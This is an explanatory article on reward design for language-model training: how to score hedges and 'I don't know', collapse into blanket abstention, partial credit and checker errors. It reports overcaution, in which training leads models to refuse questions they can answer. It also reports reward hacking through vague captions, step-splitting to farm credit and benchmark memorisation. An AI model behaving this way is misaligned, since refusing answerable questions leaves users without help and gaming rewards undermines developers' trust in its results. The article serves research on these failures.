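
In ordinary conversation, people rarely set a confidence threshold or ask for a percentage. A model may reply "I think it's 24, but I'm not certain" or "it's 24 or 12". A developer has to decide how to rank such replies against unhedged answers and "I don't know".

OpenAI published an order in 2024, in the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A newsletter article, Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, quotes the order from best to worst:

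1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This order puts correctness first, since every right answer ranks above everything else. But it gives "I don't know" its own tier above wrong answers, whereas a yes-or-no checker counts it as wrong.

OpenAI has since rewritten the document. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which organizes the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text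 with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. These statements support expressing doubt in general, but none ranks the five outcomes, so they don't confirm that OpenAI still uses the 2024 order.

### Why the order doesn't determine behaviour

A model has to choose between answering plainly, hedging and abstaining before anyone knows whether its answer is right. The best choice depends on the scores for five outcomes: a plain answer that is right or wrong, a hedged answer that is right or wrong, and an abstention. Ranking these outcomes isn't enough to determine the best choice, because very different scores can fit the same ranking.

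Suppose the scores from best to worst are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −3. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

Plain answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

Hedged answer: 0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5

"I don't know": 0

Hedging beats abstaining when *p* is above 50%, and a plain answer beats hedging when *p* is above about 83%. The table compares these scores with two other sets.

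| | Harsh on confident errors | Lenient | Hedging saves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Best to abstain | Below 50% | Below 10% | Below 50% |
| Best to hedge | 50% to 83% | 10% to 50% | Never |
| Best to answer plainly | Above 83% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

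A model trained on the lenient scores should answer plainly when it is 60% confident, while one trained on the harsh scores should hedge. With the scores in the last column, hedging is never the best choice, even though a hedged right answer still ranks second. The ranking alone determines the best choice only when the model is certain, in which case it should answer plainly if it would be right and abstain if it would be wrong.

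Strict priority on correctness doesn't by itself discourage hedging. "I think it's 24" contains the same answer as "24", so the two rank equally on correctness. Abstaining, however, gives up a chance of being right.

Putting correctness first can still make hedging pointless, depending on how a developer implements it. A gated reward gives every wrong answer the same score, so hedging doesn't help when the answer is wrong. If hedging also lowers the score slightly when the answer is right, the model should never hedge. Scoring right and wrong answers in separate bands can preserve the incentive to hedge. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1.05, a hedged right one 0.95, a hedged wrong one 0.05 and a plain wrong one −0.05. Hedging then beats a plain answer whenever confidence is below 50%. If "I don't know" scores 0.1, just above the lower band, hedging is the best choice when confidence is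 between about 6% and 50%. But if "I don't know" scores 0.5, halfway between the bands, hedging never beats both a plain answer and "I don't know".

### How a checker marks a hedge

A yes-or-no checker has no middle score, so the developer must decide whether a hedged right answer counts as right.

If an answer counts as correct whenever it mentions the right value, listing alternatives is not penalised. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the divisor count being 24, 25% to 12 and 10% to 64. Answering "24" would score 0.60 on average, "24 or 12" would score 0.85, and "24, 12 or 64" would score 0.95. Training would favour the longest list, which is the least useful to someone who needs a single number.

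If the checker accepts only a response that matches "24" exactly, "I think it's 24, but I'm not certain" scores 0. The model then gets a higher expected score by leaving out the doubt, whether it is 95% or 30% sure.

Many checkers avoid both problems by extracting only the final answer from a marked place, such as a box. Hedges outside the box then don't affect the checker's reward, so training on it neither encourages nor directly removes them. A secondary preference for short or confident prose can still remove them.

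A developer who wants to allow lists can give a list of *k* answers a score of 1/*k* when it includes the right one. "24 or 12" then earns 0.85 / 2 = 0.425 on average, less than the 0.60 for "24" alone. A list never earns more on average than the most likely answer alone, because its expected score is the average probability of its answers. However, this rule also discourages lists that would help the reader, such as two possible diagnoses that a doctor could easily tell apart with a test.

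### Vague answers that avoid errors

Long responses give a model more room to avoid errors by being vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats such vagueness as a form of reward hacking, meaning a way to raise the score without doing the task better. The paper trains a 32-billion-parameter model to write detailed image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, checks them against the image and counts the errors in each caption. A caption that mentions "a red or orange awning" is harder to mark wrong than one that says the awning is red.

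The judge's instructions count hedging as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim. The developers also multiply the reward by an ambiguity penalty:

R × exp(−*k* × max(0, *n* − *n*₀))

Here *n* is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", *n*₀ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. If *k* were 0.1, a caption with five phrases over the limit would keep about 61% of its reward.

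The model trained without this penalty used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words, compared with 0.89 for the model trained with it. In a 250-word caption, that is about four phrases instead of two. The vaguer model also had a slightly better error count relative to the reference captions (0.52 against 0.68, where lower is better), which would be expected if vague wording hid some errors. But on a separate set of 160 images, it made slightly more false claims per caption (1.60 against 1.52). These differences in errors are small and come from comparing two trained models. The comparison shows that the penalty suppresses hedging, but not that the unpenalized reward increased hedging above its starting level.

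The penalty depends on the number of hedging phrases, whether or not the doubt is justified. Once the allowance is exceeded, "possibly" is penalized equally whether the sign is blurred or sharp. The judge's instruction is better targeted because it applies only when the evidence is clear, but it relies on the judge to recognize clear evidence.

A captioning model can also avoid errors by leaving details out, which is the closest equivalent to "I don't know" in this task. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, training produced shorter captions with fewer false claims but more missing important facts. The separate error counts in *ClaimDiff-RL* let the developers adjust this tradeoff. With equal weights on all errors, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Doubling the weight on the most severe errors, with a smaller increase for moderate ones, changed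 the averages to 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts.

### Training with three outcomes

For questions with short answers, developers can give abstention its own score. TruthRL (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model scores better on average by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. Later studies that built on it found that models don't always settle near that threshold.

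In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this fixed three-way reward with a correctness-only one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last row shows their own method, KARL.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to abstain if unsure) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
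| Correctness-only reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The correctness-only reward eliminated abstention early in training. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by almost four fifths, but the model also gave fewer right answers than before training. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reward raised abstention from 32.5% to 83.0% and cut right answers from 23.0% to 11.9%.

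Gao and colleagues explain this as an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so every abstention gets a positive advantage. Abstaining is better than being wrong on those questions, but the updates can also make the model abstain on questions it could learn to answer. Once the model abstains in every response in a group, it stops learning from that question.

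KARL gives abstaining a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one response in the group is right, and a reward of 1 if none is. Training begins with a correctness-only reward on part of the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to abstain.

The last column of the table is the score that TruthRL's reward measures. KARL's model scores higher on it than TruthRL's, so training with the fixed reward didn't reach the best policy even as measured by that reward. The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses less than about 0.5, the model trained with the correctness-only reward scores highest. KARL's model leads at penalties from about 0.5 to 1.5, and TruthRL's from 1.5 to about 3. Above that, abstaining on every question would beat all four models.

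KARL also counts a question as one the model can answer if even one response in the group is right. A model that always answers and is right 10% of the time gets at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight. In those groups, abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer, so the reward encourages guessing.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the group's success rate more gradually. It keeps TruthRL's rewards but adds 1 − 2*s* to the advantage of each abstention, where *s* is the share of attempted answers that are right. An abstention's advantage rises by 0.33 if a third of those answers are right and falls by 0.33 if two thirds are.

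This adjustment doesn't change which questions the model should skip. If abstaining were worth 1 − 2*s* instead of 0, it would still be better than attempting an answer only when the chance of being right is below 50%, but its margin over attempting would double. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the adjustment raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63. It also strengthens the push towards abstention when every attempt is wrong, the push that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

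In practice, TIAR made little difference. It scored higher than TruthRL on combined coverage and precision of abstentions on 17 of 31 test sets, and it was more accurate on 11 of 24. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Each method had a single training run, so random variation could explain differences this small.

### Small changes in the score for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know". A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so if abstaining scores *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above (1 + *r*) / 2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an "I don't know" option.

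| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstain | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model abstained, which makes sense because even a random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen still answered more than half.

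Abstaining every time may have been close to the best Granite could do. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. If it couldn't tell which answers were right, it should abstain on everything once the threshold is above 46.8%. It evidently could tell to some extent, because when the reward for abstaining was 0, it gave 15 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions. With a reward of 0.3, the same behavior would score 15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78 = 32.4 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for abstaining every time. The test had only about 100 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

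On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After training with *r* at −0.25, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After further training with *r* at −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell to 26%, but right answers fell to 35%, from 66% with reinforcement learning alone.

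### How penalties for errors can silence a model

An ideal decision-maker that loses *L* points for an error answers whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold for that penalty. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can instead push a model towards refusing every question, including those it knows the answers to.

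Suppose *L* is 4.5, so the threshold is about 82%. Of 100 training questions, the model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 80 and a 95% chance on each of the other 20. An answer earns an average of

*m* = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L* = 5.5*p* − 4.5

Answering scores an average of −3.125 on each hard question and +0.725 on each easy one. Answering everything scores −235.5 in total, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 14.5. A model that moves from answering everything to answering nothing therefore gets 94% of the possible improvement, even though it is no longer useful.

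To see why training may stop there, let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question. The model calculates *a* from an internal score *v* using the logistic function, so a higher *v* means a greater willingness to answer. If a developer raises the expected reward while penalizing drift from the starting model, the push on *v* is

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *v*₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The collapse then takes four steps.

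1. The hard questions have a negative *m*, so training lowers *v* on them.
2. The model uses many of the same parameters for every question, so *v* also falls on the easy ones. The 80 bad bets push it down much harder than the 20 good ones push it up.
3. As *a* approaches 0, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) does too. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The easy questions still favour answering, but they now have almost no effect.
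4. The drift penalty should pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, but the same tiny factor multiplies that pull as well.

The drift penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. If the model starts by answering 88% of the time, refusing every question adds a penalty of β × log(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1β per question. At β = 0.05, that is 0.11 points, while refusing everything avoids an average loss of about 2.07 points.

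A developer watching the average reward would see it rise from a large negative value towards zero and could easily mistake this for progress. The model can eventually escape because the easy questions still push it in the right direction, but this may take an extremely long time.

The proof depends on three conditions. First, average accuracy must be below the threshold, so that answering every question loses points on average. Second, the questions must share a limited internal signal that determines whether the model answers. If each question had its own *v*, the easy ones would settle at *v*₀ + *m*/β, where the model answers almost every time. Third, abstention must be a separate action that the model can choose during training.

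Dividing rewards by their spread, which can erase the size of a penalty, also makes training favour answering at too low a confidence when answers are rare. If only one of eight responses is an answer, its advantage is +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, so training favours answering above 50% confidence instead of the intended 82%. Leaving out the division restores the intended penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse, and neither does discarding groups in which every response abstains.

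### Testing the collapse

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using factual questions and the 82% threshold. The model rarely got about 80% of the training questions right, and it got the rest right at least 90% of the time. The first word of each response had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could directly read the probability of answering.

The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could reliably answer correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

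The reward updates from the hard questions caused the collapse. In a control run without those updates but otherwise identical, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. These runs didn't divide rewards by their spread, so that division can't explain the collapse.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still did not answer many questions it could have answered correctly.

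The experiments convincingly demonstrate the mechanism in a setting designed to produce it. Both models belong to the same family, the researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions, and refusal was a single fixed option. The experiments didn't include free-text refusals, where a model can abstain in many ways or give a partial answer.

### Always answer, then decide what to show

The proposed repair removes "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only when people use it. With *c* for correctness and *q* for the reported confidence, the reward in the experiments was

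R = 2*c* + 1 − (*q* − *c*)²

This is RLCR with a larger reward for correctness and a constant added. Every response now includes an answer, so each one gives the model information about whether its confidence was justified. A single factor near zero can't reduce both the reward and the drift penalty to almost nothing.

The larger weight on correctness matters most on hard questions, where RLCR gives a model with low confidence little reward for improving its answers. With a weight of 2, the expected reward rises with accuracy at a rate of 1 + 2*q* instead of 2*q*, where *q* is the model's confidence, so the rate never falls below 1.

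In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of well-known questions on which the model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In the single run with the larger model, the share reached 98%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so the results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. Earlier attempts to train stated confidence sometimes left it almost unchanged.

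The repair also needs a checker that grades hedged answers correctly. If a judge sometimes gives credit for vague text, the model can appear more accurate by being vague and then report high confidence. Che and colleagues therefore limit their claims to answers that a program can grade.

### Why some training runs don't collapse

TruthRL and TIAR reduced errors without driving their models to refuse everything. This is compatible with the theory, because both use a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, and average accuracy on their training questions may have been higher than that. When Che and colleagues lowered the penalty to 1 in their simulation, the threshold fell below the average accuracy of 55%, and they found no collapse.

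The medical exam results also fit this condition. Granite started at 46.8% accuracy. It abstained on at most 7% of questions at the thresholds below that, 25% and 37.5%, but on 78% and 100% at the higher thresholds of 50% and 65%. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never abstained on more than 41%. Poor self-knowledge would produce a similar pattern, though, so these results alone can't show that training had trapped Granite.

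KARL's comparison is stronger evidence of a trap. Before training, only 41% of Llama's attempted answers were right, which is below the 50% threshold. After correctness-only training, it got 56.3% of all questions right, so answering everything would have earned points on average. Under the three-way reward, the model seems to have learned to abstain before it could improve that much. It still answered 46% of the questions, far more than in the theory's worst case.

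A high threshold doesn't always lead to collapse either. The model that He and colleagues trained to follow stated thresholds still answered about half the questions at a 90% threshold, perhaps because its training mixed different thresholds and limited the largest penalties.

Developers can check for the main condition before training by making the model answer every question and comparing its average accuracy with the threshold. If accuracy is below the threshold, they can add easier questions, start with a smaller penalty, or begin with correctness-only training, as KARL does. During training, they should track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, because the average reward can improve while that share falls to zero.

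## What happens to partly right work?

A correctness-only reward gives the mostly sound attempt at the divisor problem, which left out the 5, a score of 0, the same as a blank page. This does little harm on problems the model often solves, because it has complete solutions to learn from. On hard problems, it may have only partly right attempts to learn from.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, independently on each try. The chance that a group of *n* attempts contains no success is

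(1 − *p*)ⁿ

*I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, at a success rate of 10%, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail about 18.5% of the time. At a success rate of 2%, the chance is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The model learns nothing from such a group because all 16 attempts get the same reward.

A lone success has a large effect. If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, compared with +1 for each right answer in a group where half are right. So a model can still learn a hard problem under all-or-nothing credit, but only after it happens to produce a right answer. At a success rate of 2%, it needs 35 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

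Groups without a signal are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a standard run on mathematics problems with groups of eight and found identical rewards within the group in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In some of these groups every answer was correct, which may explain the rise. Verma recommends tracking the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step, because learning can stop while the other training figures still look normal.

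A developer can reduce the number of all-wrong groups without giving any partial credit. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) addresses a set of problems of which the model solved only about 35% within 16 tries under ordinary training. Its method gives the model the opening of a worked solution to continue, and adjusts the opening's length to reach a chosen success rate. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

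### Credit below every right answer

Strict priority leaves room to rank the failures, as HERO's bands do. If *h* is the share of a wrong response that is sound, a developer could use

R = 1 for a right answer

R = 0.5*h* for a wrong answer

When wrong answers get partial credit for progress, every correct answer still scores above every wrong one, but a group of all-wrong answers usually contains different scores. The stall on hard problems therefore comes from giving no credit for progress, which is a choice about how to score wrong answers.

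In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) base one such method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), on a study of failed solutions. Among 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. However, it had 32 tries from each opening, so some of those successes may simply reflect the many extra tries.

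VPPO uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step. It gives the words before that step a value of 0.5 and the rest of the response 0, then subtracts the group's average. Suppose every response in a group is wrong, but the first 34% of each is sound. The average is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, so training reinforces the sound openings with an advantage of +0.33 and discourages everything after them with an advantage of −0.17.

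The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The two middle methods also use step scores but give the whole response a single reward.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Right or wrong only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score mixed with correctness | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
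| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO beats the right-or-wrong reward by a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points. The other two methods did worse than the right-or-wrong reward in five of six comparisons. With a single reward for the whole response, training makes the sound steps and the mistake both more likely or both less likely, so partial credit can reinforce the mistake too.

In theory, the benefit could be far larger. For a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that learning from final answers alone requires at least about 2ᴴ/*H* samples, where *H* is the number of steps, while learning with prefix credit requires about *H*. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The small gains in the table suggest that real problems are much less extreme than this tree, or that the process reward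 model often misplaces the first error.

Prefix credit also created a new way to cheat. The first version rewarded all the text before the first error, so the model learned to lengthen that text by splitting its work into many tiny steps. The developers removed most of this incentive by leaving the last part of the text before the error unrewarded. Using step scores as the main reward is riskier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe such a run, in which accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. Using the process reward model only when every attempt had failed avoided the problem.

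Restricting partial credit to ties can also remove much of its benefit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained search agents with two kinds of credit for finding useful material. When this credit was given only in groups whose answers all had the same score, F1 (the overlap with the reference answer) was about 2.2 points lower than when it was given in every group. The restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, which may account for some of the loss. Strict priority for correctness doesn't require this restriction, because partial credit can still rank the wrong answers in a group that also contains right ones.

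### Passing some of the tests

For code, the obvious measure of progress is the share of tests a program passes. By that measure, a program that passes 33 of 34 tests earns 0.97, which is still less than the 1 a program earns for passing them all.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this reward with one given only for passing every test. They trained three models with 16 attempts per problem, and also trained one of them with RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's spread. Each cell gives the share of test problems solved in one try, then within 16 tries.

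| Model and algorithm | Paid for passing all tests | Paid for share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, group-relative | 40.6% / 57.6% | 40.9% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 58.8% | 40.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 46.4% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, group-relative | 22.9% / 30.5% | 22.8% / 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first comparison, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end. In every comparison, the share of problems solved within 16 tries was about 2 points lower for models trained with partial credit. Starting with partial credit and switching to the all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through didn't clearly help either.

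To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and measured whether an update based on partial credit made a known correct program more likely. On average, it barely did. The share of tests passed was often a poor measure of how close a program was to being right. One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach and a fixable bug scored lower, so partial credit reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the better approach.

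A judge model found the same conflict in 57.4% of the 392 problems. In each of these, at least one program with an unhelpful approach had a positive advantage and at least one nearly correct program had a negative one. The judge may have misclassified some programs, but its finding fits the tiny effect of the updates. VPPO avoids this particular difficulty because the opening it rewards can be part of a complete solution, whereas a brute-force program usually has to be rewritten from scratch to become efficient.

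### Settling for half a solution

Even an accurate measure of partial progress can lead a model to settle for imperfect work. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a model whose programs always pass 90% of the tests earns an average of 0.9. A model that writes a perfect program 80% of the time, and otherwise fails every test, earns 0.8. The reward favours the model that never writes a perfect program, even though it scores every perfect program above every imperfect one, so putting correctness first among responses does not guarantee that it comes first among policies.

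Partial credit can also delay learning when the fully right response would earn the most. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model in which each possible response has its own internal score, and training raises that score at the rate

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives a fully right response 1% of the time, a half-right one 40% of the time, and one of many different wrong ones the rest of the time. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.21. The right response's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079, and the half-right one's at 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.116, about 15 times as fast. The half-right response takes probability from the others, so the right one becomes even rarer at first and gets even less reinforcement. If half-right work earned 0 instead, the average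 reward would be 0.01, and training would make the half-right response less likely and the right one more likely.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the right response is rare enough at the start. But their proof assumes that training takes every possible response into account, however rare. In this example, a real group of 16 responses would contain no right one 85% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from a right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit also needn't cause a delay if learning the half-right response makes the right one more likely too, as it might when the half-right response is a sound first step.

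An experiment tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including unequal pairs that the model learned quickly with partial credit but failed to learn without it. A developer therefore can't tell from the starting success rates alone which reward will work better.

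### How a failure gets a positive advantage

A wrong answer can get a positive advantage because the other answers in its group are worse. For this reason, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue for changing the group average. They trained a model to compare two solutions and rate the correct one higher. A right judgement earned 1 or 0.5, depending on how clearly the ratings separated the solutions, and a wrong one earned −1 or −2.

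In one example, the model rated an incorrect program above a correct one and earned −1. The group's average was −1.125, so the advantage was

−1 − (−1.125) = +0.125

If seven judgements in a group of eight earn −1 and one earns −2, the average is −1.125. All eight are wrong, yet training would make the seven more likely because they score above the average. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

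This sign inversion still keeps correctness first among responses, because any correct judgement in the group would have had a higher advantage. It is hard to avoid when a developer wants to train on groups where every response is wrong. Advantages measured from the group's average always add up to zero, so if the scores differ, at least one wrong response gets a positive advantage. That may be useful when the response is a nearly finished solution, but it is harmful when the response is a dead end that happens to score well.

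Garg and colleagues' remedy, CoRPO, uses 0 as the baseline whenever the group's average reward is below 0. The advantages in the example become −1 for seven judgements and −2 for the eighth. The worse failure still gets the larger penalty, but training no longer reinforces any of the eight.

CoRPO's model scored about 1.5 points lower than the standard method's on the kind of problem used in training, and between 0.2 and 1.5 points higher on the other kind. After training on coding problems, it scored 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for the standard method. After training on mathematics, it scored 61.5% on mathematics and 47.2% on coding, compared with 63.0% and 47.0%. CoRPO also lowers the advantages of right answers in mostly wrong groups, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing sign inversion.

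### Partial credit that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of partial credit never changes which policies are best. The developer chooses a potential Φ(*s*), a number that says how promising a situation *s* is. For a language model, *s* can be the text written so far. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the developer chooses, the optimal policies with the extra reward are the same as those without it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the converse. If a developer wants this guarantee without knowing anything about how the environment works, the extra reward must have this form, apart from rescaling the original reward and adding a constant.

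The guarantee holds because the extra rewards cancel. In the divisor problem with γ = 1, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 after a correct factorization, 0.6 after stating the right rule, and 0 at the end. The attempt that forgot the 5 earns 0.3, another 0.3, and then −0.6 when it finishes, so its total is 0. A right answer reached by the same route earns the same extra rewards plus 1 for correctness. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when tasks have a finite length, the potential at the end has to be 0 for this to work. Otherwise a model could earn extra reward by ending in a promising but wrong position.

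From a given starting point, the extra reward shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount. If the original reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, policies therefore stay ranked by accuracy. VPPO does not guarantee this. Under its reward, a model that always starts well but never finishes correctly averages 0.5, while one that is right 40% of the time and otherwise fails at the first step averages 0.4.

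According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), an ordinary one-time milestone bonus can change which route is best, and a bonus for every step can favour longer routes.

The same cancellation limits what potential-based shaping can do for language models. If an algorithm used only each response's total reward, every wrong answer would still get 0, so the model would learn nothing from a group of all wrong answers. Shaping helps only when the algorithm links each step to the rewards that soon follow it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

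A good potential would be the chance of reaching a right answer from the current point. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies this idea to proofs, where the potential would rise along valid steps and drop sharply at the first error. Nobody knows that chance exactly, so the paper treats the formula as a model of good step-by-step credit.

### When the checker rejects right work

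Partial credit relies on the checker to identify failures correctly. Under strict priority, if the checker rejects correct work, no amount of sound reasoning can make up for the error.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems that experts had already screened, still contains many such errors, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). The tests demanded a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for features the description didn't mention in 18.8%. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 flawed problems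 alone make up 16% of it.

One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A correct fix that uses any other name fails as soon as the tests load, so it would earn nothing even if credit were given for the share of those tests passed. In another case, the description covers only one of the three bugs tested. Partial credit could reward a program that fixes just that bug, though less than one that fixes all three. These tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled an unstated parameter name from the software's release notes.

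Checkers often reject correct answers in mathematics too. In the data that *TinyV* (2025) examined, 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. The checker made most of these errors because the response or the answer key contained ordinary words that its rules couldn't match.

If such errors are random, they mainly weaken the training signal. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still earn more. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited.

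Rejecting right answers does more harm on problems the model rarely solves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without an answer key rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and the checker rejects half of its right answers, the chance that a group of 16 attempts earns no reward rises from 72% to 85%.

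With strict priority, the remedy is to correct the label. *TinyV* adds a small model that rechecks every answer the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But the second model may wrongly accept some answers, and how often it does so is unknown.

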